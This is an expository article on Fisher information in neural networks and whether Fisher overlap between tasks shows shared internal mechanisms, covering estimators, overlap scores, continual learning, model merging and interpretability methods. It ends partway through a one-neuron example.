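# Whether shared Fisher sensitivity between tasks implies shared internal mechanisms

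## What Fisher information measures in a neural network

The Fisher information matrix measures how strongly a statistical model's predictions change when its parameters change slightly. Ronald Fisher introduced the idea in 1922 to describe how much an observation reveals about an unknown quantity. Machine-learning researchers now use it to speed up neural network training, choose which parameters to delete, and judge how similar two tasks are. Those who compare tasks this way often also infer that a network with similar Fisher matrices on two tasks must handle both with the same internal mechanisms. Whether that follows depends first on what the matrix contains.

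### Weights, loss and gradient

A neural network turns an input, such as the pixels of a photograph, into an output through a series of layers. Each unit in a layer multiplies each number from the previous layer by a *weight*, adds up the results (usually with a constant) and passes the sum through a fixed function, typically a nonlinear one. The result is the unit's *activation*. Activations vary with the input, but the weights change only when someone trains or edits the network. The Fisher matrix concerns the weights.

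The final output describes a probability distribution over possible answers, where p(y | x, θ) is the probability that a network with weights θ assigns to answer y on input x. The *loss* is a number that measures how badly the output fits the correct answer, and it is usually −log p(y | x, θ), up to a constant. Martens (2014) explains in *New insights and perspectives on the natural gradient method* that squared error corresponds to a bell curve centred on the network's output, and that cross-entropy, the usual loss for classifiers, corresponds to a list of class probabilities. A *task* is a distribution of inputs together with a loss used to evaluate the network on them. For example, sorting photographs of dogs by breed and sorting photographs of cars by maker are different tasks.

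The *gradient* of a quantity is a list of slopes, one per weight. Each slope is the rate at which the quantity changes as that weight increases and the others stay fixed. The symbol ∇log p stands for the gradient of the log-probability.

### The definition, and why it gives a distance

The Fisher matrix is the average

F(θ) = E[∇log p ∇log pᵀ].

The product inside the brackets is a matrix whose entry in row i and column j is slope i times slope j. The average is over inputs x from the task and, for each input, over answers y drawn from the network's own predicted distribution, so it does not use the correct answers.

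What makes this particular average interesting is its link to the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, a standard measure of how far one probability distribution lies from another. Suppose someone moves the weights from θ to θ + d. The KL divergence between the old and new predictions is the average of log p(y | x, θ) − log p(y | x, θ + d), with y following the old predictions. Expanding the second logarithm around θ gives

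KL = −dᵀE[∇log p] − ½ dᵀE[∇²log p] d + terms of third order in d,

where ∇² is the table of second derivatives. The first term is zero, because E[∇log p] = Σ p · (∇p / p) = ∇Σp, and probabilities always sum to 1. For the second term, the rules of calculus give ∇²log p = ∇²p / p − ∇log p ∇log pᵀ. The average of ∇²p / p vanishes for the same reason as before, so E[∇²log p] = −F, and what remains is

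KL ≈ ½ dᵀF d.

Dangel, Mucsányi and colleagues (2025) motivate the matrix in the same way in *Kronecker-factored Approximate Curvature (KFAC) From Scratch*. Two settings of the weights can be far apart and still give nearly the same predictions. F converts distance between weights into distance between predictions, at least for small steps.

### Reading the entries

A small example is the model f = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂, which predicts that y is normally distributed with mean f and variance 1. Then log p = −½(y − f)² plus a constant, and its gradient with respect to the weights is (y − f)x, where x is the input vector. The outer product of this gradient with itself is (y − f)² xxᵀ. When y is drawn from the model's own predictions, (y − f)² averages to 1, so the Fisher matrix is F = E[xxᵀ]. Its diagonal entries are the mean squares of x₁ and x₂, and both off-diagonal entries are the mean of x₁x₂.

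Suppose the two inputs have mean square 1 and usually move together, with a mean product of 0.9. Raising w₁ alone by 0.1 changes the predictions by a KL divergence of ½ × 0.01 × 1 = 0.005, and so does raising w₂ alone. A diagonal entry means exactly this: the effect of moving one weight while everything else stands still. A large entry marks a weight whose small changes alter the predictions a lot. The off-diagonal entry comes in when both weights move. Raising both by 0.1 costs 0.019, nearly four times as much as either change alone, because the two changes to the output reinforce each other. Raising w₁ and lowering w₂ by the same amount costs only 0.001, because they nearly cancel. (Someone who kept only the diagonal would predict 0.01 in both cases.)

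The eigenvalues of this matrix measure sensitivity to combined changes in the weights. The eigenvalue is 1.9 for the direction in which both weights increase together and 0.1 for the direction in which one increases and the other decreases. A small eigenvalue therefore marks a combined change that barely affects the predictions, even if each weight has a sizable diagonal entry. In a deeper network with the same unit noise and a single output, the gradient ∇f replaces x, so F = E[∇f ∇fᵀ]. Karakida, Akaho and Amari (2019), in *Universal Statistics of Fisher Information in Deep Neural Networks*, found that in very wide networks with random weights, most eigenvalues are close to zero while the largest is very large.

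In a language model, which predicts the next token (a word or part of one), a weight with a tiny diagonal entry can still have a large effect on activations and on the scores, or *logits*, that the network computes for every token. The network converts the logits into probabilities, and adding the same amount to every logit leaves the probabilities unchanged. At a given point in a text, a weight's diagonal entry is the variance, under the predicted probabilities, of the rates at which that weight moves the different logits. The entry is therefore small when the weight moves the logits of all the likely tokens by similar amounts. *Understanding LLM Parameter Update Sparsity through the Lens of Fisher* (2026) offers this as a possible explanation of why so many entries are small.

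### A local measure without a sign

The formula ½ dᵀF d holds for small steps from one particular θ. It is exact at any distance in the linear model above, but this doesn't carry over to real networks. Suppose f = tanh(wx), with x equal to +1 or −1, unit noise and w = 5. Tanh flattens out near +1 and −1, so small changes in w barely affect the output, and the Fisher entry for w is about 0.00000003. Using this entry in the formula gives a KL divergence of about 0.0000004 for setting w to zero. The true figure is 0.5, because the output goes from nearly ±1 to 0. The formula therefore underestimates the effect of removing the model's only weight by a factor of about a million.

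This matters when using the matrix to measure the "importance" of part of a network, because F describes small changes and deleting that part is a large one. The matrix also changes as training moves the weights. For example, if w falls to 1, the same entry rises to about 0.18.

Squaring also discards the overall sign of a gradient, because the products of slopes stay the same when every slope changes sign. For example, suppose a model computes f = wx, with w = 0, and the correct answer is always 1 on two tasks. The input is always +1 on task A and always −1 on task B. Raising w reduces the loss on A and increases it on B by the same amount to first order, so any training step on w that helps one task hurts the other. Yet the Fisher matrix is 1 for both. In models with more weights, the off-diagonal entries show whether raising two weights moves the output in the same direction or in opposite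 directions, but the overall direction is lost and cannot be recovered by comparing the two tasks' matrices.

### The empirical Fisher and the Hessian

Two other matrices are often called the Fisher. The *Hessian* is the matrix of second derivatives of the loss on the data, and it describes how the loss curves. The *empirical Fisher* is the average of ∇log p ∇log pᵀ, computed with the labels in the data instead of labels drawn from the model's predictions.

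Martens gives a one-weight example in which the Fisher and the empirical Fisher differ. The model predicts θ for every input, with unit-variance Gaussian noise, and the data consist of one observation, y = 0, so the loss is ½θ². The Hessian and the Fisher are both 1 for every θ. The empirical Fisher is θ², which is 9 at θ = 3, 0.01 at θ = 0.1, and 0 at the optimum, θ = 0, even though the predictions are equally sensitive to θ at all three values.

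The Fisher and the Hessian are both averages of −∇²log p, the Fisher over answers drawn from the model and the Hessian over answers in the data. For squared error with one output, Karakida and colleagues write the Hessian as the Fisher minus the average of (y − f)∇²f. The two are therefore equal when the network fits every data point exactly or when f is linear in the weights. They are equal on average when the data follow the model's predictive distribution, which is the condition that *Less is MoE* (2026), a study of pruning in language models, gives for the equality.

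The empirical Fisher matches the Fisher only under stronger conditions. Kunstner, Balles and Hennig (2019), in *Limitations of the Empirical Fisher Approximation for Natural Gradient Descent*, show that it approaches the Fisher at the minimum of the loss if the model can represent the true distribution of answers and there is enough data, relative to the model's capacity, to recover that distribution. They doubt that deep networks meet both conditions. High accuracy does not guarantee that a model can represent the true distribution. In their logistic-regression examples, the models that could not do so classified at least 85% of cases correctly, while the one that could classified 73% correctly. *Affect and Effect* (2026) reports that the two matrices did converge on a brain-recording dataset once the sample reached about 500. This result covers only one model and dataset, and sample size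 alone would not have been enough to make the matrices converge.

Using the empirical Fisher in place of the Fisher can change a comparison of tasks, as a two-class example shows. Suppose a weight changes the logit of the correct class, relative to the other, at unit rate, and the network gives the correct answer probability p. That example contributes p(1 − p) to the Fisher and (1 − p)² to the empirical Fisher. When the network is confidently right, at p = 0.99, it contributes 0.0099 to the Fisher and 0.0001 to the empirical Fisher. When the network is confidently wrong, at p = 0.01, it contributes 0.0099 and 0.98. The two cases count equally in the Fisher, but the wrong one counts 9,801 times as much in the empirical Fisher, so a few mislabelled examples could dominate a task's empirical Fisher matrix.

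Inconsistent terminology makes these distinctions harder to follow. Kunstner and colleagues note that authors close to statistics use "empirical Fisher" for the matrix with sampled inputs and model-generated answers, as Karakida and colleagues do, while many machine-learning papers call the version with data labels simply "the Fisher". For example, *Fisher-Orthogonal Projected Natural Gradient Descent for Continual Learning* (2026) gives a formula for the "diagonal Fisher" that averages over the labels in the dataset.

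### How much the estimator matters

The number of entries in the full matrix is the square of the number of weights, so most applications keep only the diagonal, which they estimate in different ways. In *On the Computation of the Fisher Information in Continual Learning*, van de Ven (2025) compared five of these estimates in elastic weight consolidation, a method that keeps a network from forgetting old tasks by penalizing changes to weights with large Fisher entries. Van de Ven ran each version 30 times on Split CIFAR-10, a set of small images divided into five two-class tasks.

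| Version | Labels behind the gradients | Accuracy (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Exact | every class, weighted by predicted probability | 84.91 ± 0.65 |
| Exact, 500 inputs | the same, on a random subset | 84.57 ± 0.72 |
| Sampled | one random label from the prediction | 83.77 ± 0.72 |
| Empirical | the correct label | 83.28 ± 0.77 |
| Batched empirical | the correct label, squaring only after pooling a batch of 128 | 83.38 ± 0.66 |
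| No penalty | none | 69.53 ± 1.34 |

van de Ven concludes that exact computation is substantially better. The margins are standard errors, though, and if the runs are independent the gap between exact and empirical is about 1.6 standard errors, which is suggestive and no more. The firmer result concerns scale. On Split MNIST, an easier test with handwritten digits, all five versions reached about 99%, but the batched version needed a penalty strength orders of magnitude larger than the exact one.

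The lost sign explains much of that. Positive and negative gradients cancel if they are averaged before squaring, but not if each is squared first. Near the end of training the mean gradient is close to zero, so the square of an average over 128 independent examples is expected to be roughly 1/128 of the average square. If that were the only difference, only the overall scale would change, not the pattern across weights.

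Li, Dangel and colleagues (2025), in *Fishers for Free?*, supply the best evidence that crude estimates can suffice. They replaced the diagonal with a running average of squared batch gradients that Adam, a common training algorithm, already computes. Performance was comparable in six settings, including predicting which tasks are good preparation for others. Scale mattered again, as accuracy in a continual-learning test on CIFAR-100 fell from 75.30% to 61.53% without rescaling. But they compared the running average with the empirical diagonal, so the result does not show how well either version approximates the true Fisher. The running average also includes gradients from earlier settings of the weights. And two estimates can work equally well for deciding which weights to protect or delete even if they are different matrices.

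The choice of labels can affect results in large language models. Kalle, Ouerfelli and colleagues (2026) point out in *Complete-SVD* that, at each position, the empirical Fisher measures only changes in the log-probability of the token that actually came next, while the true Fisher covers the whole predicted distribution. They compared compression methods built on each, using perplexity, a measure of prediction error on text. With the compressed layers cut to 70% of their size, Llama 3-8B's perplexity on the web-text corpus C4 was 151.3 with the empirical Fisher and 103.0 with the true Fisher. The two versions gave nearly the same perplexity on Mistral-7B (34.6 and 34.7) and Qwen3-8B (50.0 and 49.9).

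Kunstner and colleagues observe that replacing each label in the data with one drawn at random from the model's prediction gives an unbiased estimate of the true Fisher, using the same amount of computation as the empirical Fisher.

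## How Fisher overlap between tasks is scored and interpreted

*Fisher overlap* is the general name for a single number that compares two tasks by their Fisher matrices. It makes sense only if both matrices come from the same architecture and list the weights in the same order. Researchers compute it in different ways, and two tasks that look almost identical on one score can look clearly different on another.

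### Three scores

Kirkpatrick, Pascanu and colleagues (2016), in *Overcoming catastrophic forgetting in neural networks*, introduced elastic weight consolidation, and used what is now called the *Fréchet overlap* to check whether their tasks depended on the same weights. (The journal version appeared in 2017.) They divide each Fisher matrix by its trace, the sum of its diagonal entries, which removes any difference in overall sensitivity. If A and B are the two rescaled matrices, the squared Fréchet distance between them is

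d² = ½ tr(A + B − 2√(AB)),

where tr is the trace and √ is the matrix square root. The overlap is 1 − d². Since A and B each have trace 1, this comes to tr √(AB). For diagonal matrices with entries aᵢ and bᵢ, it is the sum of √(aᵢbᵢ) over all the weights.

The paper also gives a second form of d², ½‖√A − √B‖, where ‖·‖ is the Frobenius norm (the square root of the sum of the squared entries). The norm should be squared. Even with that correction, the two forms agree only when the matrices commute (AB = BA). Most applications use diagonal matrices, which always commute, so the mismatch doesn't affect them, but it matters for full matrices. Suppose one task is sensitive only to w₁, and another only to w₁ and w₂ rising together. Then A has a 1 in its top left corner and zeros elsewhere, and all four entries of B are ½. The first form gives an overlap of 0.71, and the corrected second form gives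 0.50.

The *Task2Vec distance* uses only the diagonals. Achille, Maji and colleagues (2019), in *TASK2VEC*, divide each entry by the sum of the two tasks' entries for the same weight, and then take the cosine between the two resulting lists:

d = 1 − cos( a/(a + b), b/(a + b) ).

The cosine is 1 when two lists are proportional and 0 when no weight has a nonzero entry in both. The division is meant to correct for differences in scale between weights in different parts of a network. After the division, a weight with entries of 0.001 and 0.003 counts exactly as much as one with entries of 1,000 and 3,000.

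*Fisher alignment* applies the cosine directly to the two matrices, treating each as one long list of numbers:

alignment = Σ F₁ᵢⱼF₂ᵢⱼ / (‖F₁‖ ‖F₂‖).

*The Geometry of Updates* (Sweeney, 2026) computes the alignment score from empirical Fisher matrices. Its numerator is the average squared dot product between the gradients of two examples, one from each task, over all such pairs. Alignment is therefore high when gradients from the two tasks tend to lie along the same line, whether they point in the same direction or in opposite directions.

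Some made-up diagonals show how far the scores can diverge.

| Diagonal entries on the two tasks | Fréchet overlap | Fisher alignment | Task2Vec distance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Proportional to each other | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| (96, 1, 3) and (96, 3, 1) | 0.995 | 0.9996 | 0.29 |
| Many weights, unrelated random entries | 0.79 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| No sensitive weight in common | 0 | 0 | 1 |

In the second row, the tasks' Fisher entries match for one very sensitive weight and differ threefold for the other two. This difference barely affects the Fréchet overlap and the alignment, while the Task2Vec distance gives all three weights similar influence. Overall scale also affects the Task2Vec distance a little, despite the division. Multiplying the second task's entries by ten lowers the distance from 0.29 to 0.24 and does not change the other two scores.

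The third row matters more for interpretation. Its entries are independent draws from an exponential distribution, so the two tasks are unrelated, but their Fréchet overlap is 0.79. Fisher diagonals are never negative, so unrelated lists cannot cancel out to zero. The score for unrelated tasks depends on how evenly the sensitivity is spread over the weights. An overlap of 0.8 could therefore be well above chance in one layer and no higher than chance in another, so interpreting it requires a baseline, such as the score after shuffling one task's entries.

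Kirkpatrick and colleagues use the Fréchet formula to compare two tasks in one network, but it can also compare two sets of weights on one task. In *Fisher Task Distance and Its Application in Neural Architecture Search*, Le, Soltani and colleagues (2021) start two copies of a network from the same point, train one on task a and the other on task b, and compute the diagonal Fisher of both copies on b's data. They use the distance d between the two Fishers to choose which known task's architectures to search when designing a network for a new task. A small d in this setup is not evidence that either network processes the two tasks similarly.

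### The permuted-digit experiment

Kirkpatrick and colleagues built their tasks from MNIST, a set of 28×28-pixel images of handwritten digits. Each task shuffles the pixels of every image in one fixed way, and the network must still name the digit. To measure overlap, they used a network with six hidden layers of 100 units and compared two amounts of shuffling. One shuffled only an 8×8 square in the middle of the image (about 8% of the pixels), and the other shuffled a 26×26 square (about 86%).

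The overlap was measured to find out whether EWC gave each task its own weights or let the tasks share them. The paper takes a large overlap to mean that both tasks use the same weights, and so that "EWC enables sharing of representations". With the small square, the overlap was high throughout the network, but with the large square it was low in the early layers and higher near the output. The paper attributes this pattern to the tasks, which have very different inputs but the same ten labels.

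This reading requires two inferences. The first is that if small changes to these weights affect both tasks, then both tasks use these weights. The second is that if both tasks use the same weights, then they share representations, which are patterns of activation. The experiment measured only sensitivity. It did not compare activations on the two tasks or test whether removing units impaired both.

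The low overlap in the early layers is also ambiguous. The gradient for a first-layer weight is the value of its input pixel multiplied by a signal passed back from the output. If a pixel is black (zero) in every image, the Fisher entries for its weights are zero. Many pixels near the edge of MNIST images are nearly always black, and shuffling moves them. First-layer overlap would therefore drop somewhat even if the network unscrambled the image in its first layer and then processed both tasks identically.

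Near the output, by contrast, high overlap doesn't establish that the units feeding the last weights respond to the same things, such as a loop or a vertical stroke, on both tasks. Those weights feed the same ten labels in both tasks, so predictions on each task would probably be sensitive to them regardless. The small square served as a control for what high overlap looks like, but the published comparison has no similar control for how much overlap unrelated sensitivities would produce. It is therefore hard to say how much of the overlap near the output exceeds that baseline.

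### Task2Vec and biological taxonomy

The aim of Task2Vec is more modest. Achille and colleagues wanted to represent any image-classification task as a list of numbers, so that similar tasks would get similar lists. Fisher matrices from different networks are not comparable, so they put every task through the same "probe" network, a 34-layer image classifier already trained on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs. For each task they

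1. keep the probe's feature extractor fixed and retrain only the final classifier;
2. estimate the diagonal Fisher for the weights of the feature extractor;
3. average the values within each filter, a small group of weights that scans the image for one pattern.

The result has one number per filter, however many classes the task has. *Task2Vec* computes it for 1,460 tasks. Some of these use wildlife photographs from iNaturalist, and each asks for the species within one biological order, such as rodents. Grouping these tasks by Task2Vec distance reproduced the main taxonomic groups, and tasks that were close in taxonomy tended to be close in Task2Vec distance. The match was imperfect. *Task2Vec* suggests this is because telling closely related species apart sometimes requires very different features, and because some tasks had too few photographs for a good estimate.

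Agreement with taxonomy is weaker evidence than it first looks, because a rodent task differs from other tasks in its images as well as its labels. A simpler baseline, which averaged the probe's activations on each task's images and ignored the labels, recovered similar clusters on iNaturalist. On a set of clothing tasks that used the same kind of photographs and differed only in their labels, the baseline grouped the tasks together, while Task2Vec placed recognizing jeans near recognizing denim and ripped clothing. The Fisher values therefore reflect something about the task beyond the look of the images.

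Achille and colleagues say that a task's Fisher information reflects, among other things, how difficult the task is and which of the probe's features are useful for it. They don't say that the network solves similar tasks by the same computation, and their set-up would be a poor test of that because it uses the same feature extractor for every task. A small distance means that two classifiers are sensitive to the same filters, but one may treat a filter's response as evidence for a class and the other as evidence against it. The distance wouldn't show this difference, because the squared gradients are the same in both cases.

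### From shared weights to shared abilities

The stronger reading is still in use. In *Decomposing the Basic Abilities of Large Language Models*, Wang, Li and colleagues (2026) used the labels in the data to compute the diagonal Fisher of two language models, Llama3-3B and Qwen3-4B, on 15 language tasks, three each from question answering, information extraction, sentiment analysis, summarization and dialogue. They counted a weight as "activated" by a task if its Fisher value stood out, and looked mainly at the gating layers, which control how strongly units in each MLP block pass on their signals.

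Most weights were inactive on every task. Most of the weights that a given task activated were also activated by other tasks, and some were activated by all 15. The paper concludes that these shared weights "likely fulfill shared functional roles", as if the model had a stock of basic abilities and combined them to suit each task. The paper presents this as an analogy, but its method treats the abilities as real parts of the network.

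They also checked whether tasks sensitive to the same weight pull it in opposite directions, which a Fisher diagonal cannot reveal. To do this, they counted how many tasks gave positive gradients and how many gave negative ones. The signs agreed in most cases, which they took as further support for interpreting the overlap as reuse of basic abilities.

The sign check improves on overlap alone because it excludes the simplest kind of conflict. But agreement in sign has possible causes other than a shared mechanism. All 15 tasks use written instructions and mostly call for short answers, so the gradients could agree because every task pushes the model towards the same format. Two unrelated computations can also both improve when the same weight grows. The agreement is also in tension with the paper's aim of reducing interference between tasks from "conflicting gradients" on shared weights.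 Both can be true if a small number of conflicting weights causes most of the interference, but the paper does not test this.

The success of their training method, BADIT, is only weak evidence that the groups of shared weights in the Fisher analysis carry out basic abilities. BADIT splits each weight matrix into eight trainable parts, meant to correspond to basic abilities, and keeps the gradients of different parts at right angles to each other. It beat the best earlier method by an average of 2.68 points on ROUGE, a measure of how closely generated text matches a reference answer. That gain is a reason to use BADIT, but the parts come from a standard factorization of the weight matrices, followed by regrouping according to gradient direction, and the shared weights from the Fisher analysis play no role in choosing them.

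A small follow-up recorded which parts the trained model selected on 20 subjects from MMLU, a multiple-choice exam. Two parts were active on nearly all subjects, one mostly on history and sociology, and one mostly on governance, business and law. This comes closer to the claim about abilities because it concerns the parts in operation, but it shows only when each part is active and doesn't test what the part computes.

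### Uses that need only sensitivity

Much practical work with Fisher matrices needs no claim about mechanism. To protect an old skill, someone has to know which weights they can change without damaging it, but not why the other weights matter or whether a new skill would use them in the same way.

Elastic weight consolidation is the clearest case. After learning task A, the network trains on task B with the loss

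L_B(θ) + (λ/2) Σ Fᵢ(θᵢ − θᵢ\*)²,

where θ\* is the set of weights at the end of task A, Fᵢ is the diagonal Fisher on A, and λ sets the strength of the penalty. Moving a weight with a Fisher entry of 10 by 0.1 costs as much as moving one with an entry of 0.1 by a full unit. Kirkpatrick and colleagues tested this on sets of ten Atari games, learned in turn. With ordinary training the network never learned to play more than one game. With the penalty it learned several, though it fell short of ten separately trained networks, and a noise test suggested that the diagonal marks some weights as unimportant when they are not. Li and colleagues restricted their own tests of the method to settings where the network is told which task it faces, because earlier work had found that it performs poorly otherwise.

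Fisher values can also help predict forgetting in larger models. *MixSD* (2026) studies language models that learn new facts and lose older abilities in the process. It defines a "Fisher alignment ratio", which despite its name is not Fisher alignment, because it compares one Fisher matrix with one change to the weights:

R = (ΔθᵀFΔθ / ‖Δθ‖²) / (tr F / n),

where Δθ is the change made by training and n is the number of weights. The top line is the average sensitivity along the direction of the change, and the bottom line is what a random direction would give. The researchers estimated a diagonal empirical Fisher from 979 examples of general tasks, such as mathematics and coding. Across about 40 checkpoints for each of three model sizes, R correlated with forgetting at 0.56, 0.82 and 0.57. The size of the change alone managed only 0.34, 0.02 and 0.10. Checkpoints from the same training run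 are not independent, so the exact figures deserve some caution, but the gap is large at two of the three sizes.

*Simple Recipe Works* (2026) applies a similar measure to models that control robots. Average sensitivity on the earlier tasks, measured along the gradient of a new task, was 0.02 in a large model that forgot little and 0.16 in a small one that forgot a lot. The authors think the lower sensitivity probably explains why the large model forgot less. This is plausible, but it remains a guess because the comparison covers only two networks, which differ in many other ways.

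In model merging, engineers combine several trained networks into one without further training. The simplest method averages their weights. Fisher merging takes a weighted average, and with diagonal matrices each merged weight is

θ = Σ Fₖθₖ / Σ Fₖ,

where k runs over the models. Suppose a weight is 1 in a model whose Fisher entry is 9, and 3 in a model whose entry is 1. The merged value is 1.2. By the formula ½dᵀFd, this changes the two models' predictions by a total KL divergence of about 1.8, against 5 for the plain average of 2. If both entries were 9, the best available value would be 2 and the total would be 9. High overlap is thus bad news for merging when the models disagree about a weight, because there is no value that suits both. The same overlap that Kirkpatrick and colleagues took as a sign of sharing is, in this setting, a sign of competition.

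The benefits of Fisher merging vary. Li and colleagues found that it clearly beat plain averaging for eight versions of the language model T5. For four versions of another model, RoBERTa, a related method that also uses Fisher values was only slightly better than averaging. Where the models come from also matters a lot. *Model Merging in the Era of Large Language Models* (Song and Zheng, 2026) calls a shared pretrained starting point the most important factor in whether fine-tuned models can be joined by a straight path of low loss. It also cites Lubana and colleagues, who found that networks joined by such a path tend to rely on similar mechanisms. This evidence is separate from Fisher overlap because it depends on the loss at points well away from either network.

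Choosing a source for transfer is the use that depends most directly on overlap. A network trained on a similar task should make a good starting point for a new one. Achille and colleagues tested this by using Task2Vec to pick a feature extractor for each of 50 tasks in two trials, one with only wildlife tasks and the other with a mix of wildlife and clothing. The table gives the increase in error over always picking the best available extractor.

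| How the extractor was chosen | Wildlife | Mixed |
|---|---|---|
| At random | +59.5% | +112.5% |
| Always the general ImageNet one | +30.2% | +75.7% |
| Smallest Task2Vec distance | +42.5% | +40.3% |
| Distance adjusted for complexity | +10.0% | +29.2% |

In the wildlife trial, picking the most similar task worked worse than ignoring similarity. The paper's explanation is that an extractor trained on a very similar task may have learned too little if that task was simple. Its adjusted score subtracts a multiple of the source task's distance from a trivial task, which favours complex sources, and it did best of the four in both trials. The unadjusted distance did better in Li and colleagues' test on 22 language datasets, where it predicted which one to train on first better than dataset size did. Sweeney has since extended source selection to large language models with FisherSketch, a compressed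 estimate of Fisher alignment.

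## What it means for two tasks to share a mechanism

A developer who uses Fisher overlap to choose a starting network can check the choice by measuring the error on the new task. A claim that two tasks share a mechanism is harder to check, partly because people mean different things by it. Kirkpatrick and colleagues concluded that their tasks shared representations, while Wang and colleagues concluded that weights common to many tasks had shared functional roles, and these claims require different evidence.

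### Four levels of sharing

The table ranks four things that "sharing" can mean, starting with the one that says least about the computation.

| What the tasks share | What has to be true |
|---|---|
| Weights | Small changes to the same weights alter the predictions on both tasks. |
| Components | Removing the same named part of the network damages both tasks. |
| Roles | The part also responds to the same things on both tasks and affects later parts in the same way. |
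| Algorithm | The network goes through the same steps on both tasks, with the same intermediate variables. |

The *components* of a mechanism in a language model are usually attention heads, which carry information from one token to another, and MLP blocks, which process each token's activations separately. They can also be single neurons. In *ablation*, researchers remove a component by setting its output to zero or to its average, then measure how much worse the model performs.

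Two tasks can use the same component for different purposes. Li and Subramani (2026), in *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?*, point out that a head or an MLP block can represent many features at once, so tasks that rely on different features in it still share the component. In their experiments, even addition and multiple-choice science questions shared many of their important components.

A component's role includes both what it responds to and how its output affects later components. In *Task Context Shapes Component Roles in Language Models*, Mohapatra and Bassett (2026) study both aspects in attention heads, looking at which facts in a prompt each head responds to. In the two models they examined most closely, both aspects changed with the task, although the weights and the facts stayed the same. *Weights Read and Write Features* (2026) similarly describes a small piece of a weight matrix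 by the direction it reads from, the inputs on which it is active, and the direction it writes to.

*Shared Lexical Task Representations Explain Behavioral Variability In LLMs* (2026) provides evidence on both components and roles by studying attention heads that represent which task a prompt calls for. On average, 73% of a task's heads were the same under two styles of prompting, and the shared heads also produced the same outputs. The paper notes that using the same heads does not guarantee the same outputs, since a head that serves different tasks often produces different outputs for each.

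To test for a shared algorithm, a researcher needs a hypothesis about its steps. Suppose the hypothesis is that a network computes a + b + c by first computing S = a + b and then adding c. On 1 + 2 + 3, S is 3, and on 4 + 5 + 6, S is 9. The researcher copies the activations thought to hold S from the second run into the first and lets the network finish. If the hypothesis is right, the network should answer 9 + 3 = 12.

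This kind of swap is called an *interchange intervention*, and *Causal Abstraction* (2023) sets out the theory behind it. *MIB* (2025), a benchmark for interpretability methods, counts an algorithm as an abstraction of a network if every such swap gives the output that the algorithm predicts. Real networks rarely fit a hypothesis perfectly, so fit can also be a matter of degree. *A Philosophical Introduction to Language Models* (2024) describes it as the proportion of swaps that have the predicted effect. On this account, a network runs the same algorithm on two tasks if one hypothesis passes the test on both.

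The levels are ranked by how much they reveal about the computation, and sharing at a higher level does not guarantee sharing at the lower ones. Csordás, van Steenkiste and Schmidhuber note in *Are Neural Nets Modular?* (2020) that two tasks can share a neuron but reach it through different weights. Two copies of the same algorithm may also have no weights in common.

### Mechanisms as vectors in weight space

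Braun, Bushnaq and colleagues (2025), in *Interpretability in Parameter Space*, define mechanisms without relying on named parts such as neurons or heads. They treat the network's weights as one long vector and split it into a sum of other vectors of the same length. These vectors count as the network's mechanisms if they meet three conditions:

- **Faithfulness:** they add up to the original weights.
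- **Minimality:** on any given input, as few of them as possible are enough to reproduce the network's output.
- **Simplicity:** each involves as little machinery as possible, measured by the rank of its matrices. A matrix of rank one reads a single direction in its input and writes a single direction in its output.

Suppose a network stores the fact that the sky is blue across many neurons in several layers. Under this definition, one vector in weight space can still hold that fact. Removing the vector changes the output only on inputs that require the fact. Two tasks share a mechanism if the network needs the same vector for inputs from both. This test measures the effect of removing a vector on each input, while the Fisher matrix measures sensitivity to small weight changes, averaged over a task.

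Attribution-based parameter decomposition starts with a set of candidate vectors. It uses gradients to estimate how much each one affects the output on a given input, then runs the network with only the highest-scoring vectors. Training adjusts the vectors until this reduced network matches the original, while penalties keep their sum close to the original network's parameters and their ranks low.

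In one test, a network with 50 neurons had to compute 100 functions, one for each input xᵢ. Each function was xᵢ + relu(xᵢ), where relu leaves positive numbers unchanged and turns negative ones into zero. Because there were more functions than neurons, the network used the same neurons for several functions. The method still found a separate vector for each function. Removing half the vectors barely changed the output if the relevant one remained, but greatly increased the error if it was removed too. The separation was imperfect because some vectors also carried part of a second function. Even so, two tasks that needed different functions could share neurons while relying on different mechanisms.

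*Stochastic Parameter Decomposition* (2025) keeps the definition and changes the method. In *Interpreting Language Model Parameters*, Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues (2026) extended the approach to a language model with 67 million weights and made the test for removability stricter. Suppose two pieces of the weights have opposite effects that cancel out. Removing both leaves the output unchanged, but removing only one changes it. The new test counts both as needed, because it requires the output to stay the same under every combination of removals, including partial ones. The method split the model's weight matrices into about 10,000 active rank-one pieces, of which an average of 205 were needed at each token.

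The decomposition only partly passed its own test. When the researchers searched for the most damaging combination of supposedly unneeded pieces, the KL divergence from the original predictions was 0.83 after 20 search steps and 25 after 160. They argue that complete robustness to such searches is not necessarily desirable, and they leave open whether mechanisms in this sense exist outside toy networks. *Targeted Recovery of Weight-Space Mechanisms From Neural Networks* (2026) reports that the method can also overlook a mechanism that duplicates another, because it rewards using few pieces. This happened in a toy model with built-in duplicates, and there are early signs of it in a decomposition of how a model handles CSS, the language that styles web pages.

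### The inference in three premises

The argument from Fisher overlap to a shared mechanism has three premises:

1. High overlap means that both losses react to the same weight changes.
2. A loss that reacts to a weight shows that the task uses that weight.
3. Two tasks that use the same weights run the same computation.

Premise 1 mostly holds. A high score means that small changes to the most sensitive weights alter the predictions on both tasks. The same change may still lower the loss on one task and raise it on the other, because the Fisher matrix doesn't record whether a change raises or lowers the loss. The score can also be high when the tasks differ in their less sensitive weights, as with the Fisher diagonals (96, 1, 3) and (96, 3, 1).

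Premise 2 depends on what "uses" means. If it means only that changing the weight would change the predictions, the premise is true. It can be false if "uses" means that the task would suffer without the weight. In the model f = wx with w = 0, the Fisher entry for w is 1, but deleting w does nothing because it is already zero. (The converse fails too: the tanh model depended entirely on a weight whose Fisher entry was almost zero.)

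These two premises establish that the tasks share weights, and they usually make it reasonable to guess that the tasks share components too. A weight inside a neuron can affect the model's output only through that neuron. If the predictions on both tasks are sensitive to the weight, they must also be sensitive to the neuron's output, though only an ablation would show whether both tasks need the neuron.

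Inferring shared roles or a shared algorithm from this requires premise 3, which is false if "the same computation" means the same role or algorithm. The premise is trivially true if the phrase means only that a fixed network applies the same formula to every input, but in that sense even unrelated tasks share all their computation, so measuring overlap adds no information.

### One neuron, two tasks

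A network with one neuron and three weights is enough to show this:

y = v · relu(w₁f₁ + w₂f₂), with v = 1 and w₁ = w₂ = 2.

Each input, f₁ and f₂, equals 1 when its feature is present and 0 otherwise. Only f₁ is 1 in task A, and only f₂ is 1 in task B. The output is 2 on both tasks, with unit noise as in the earlier examples.

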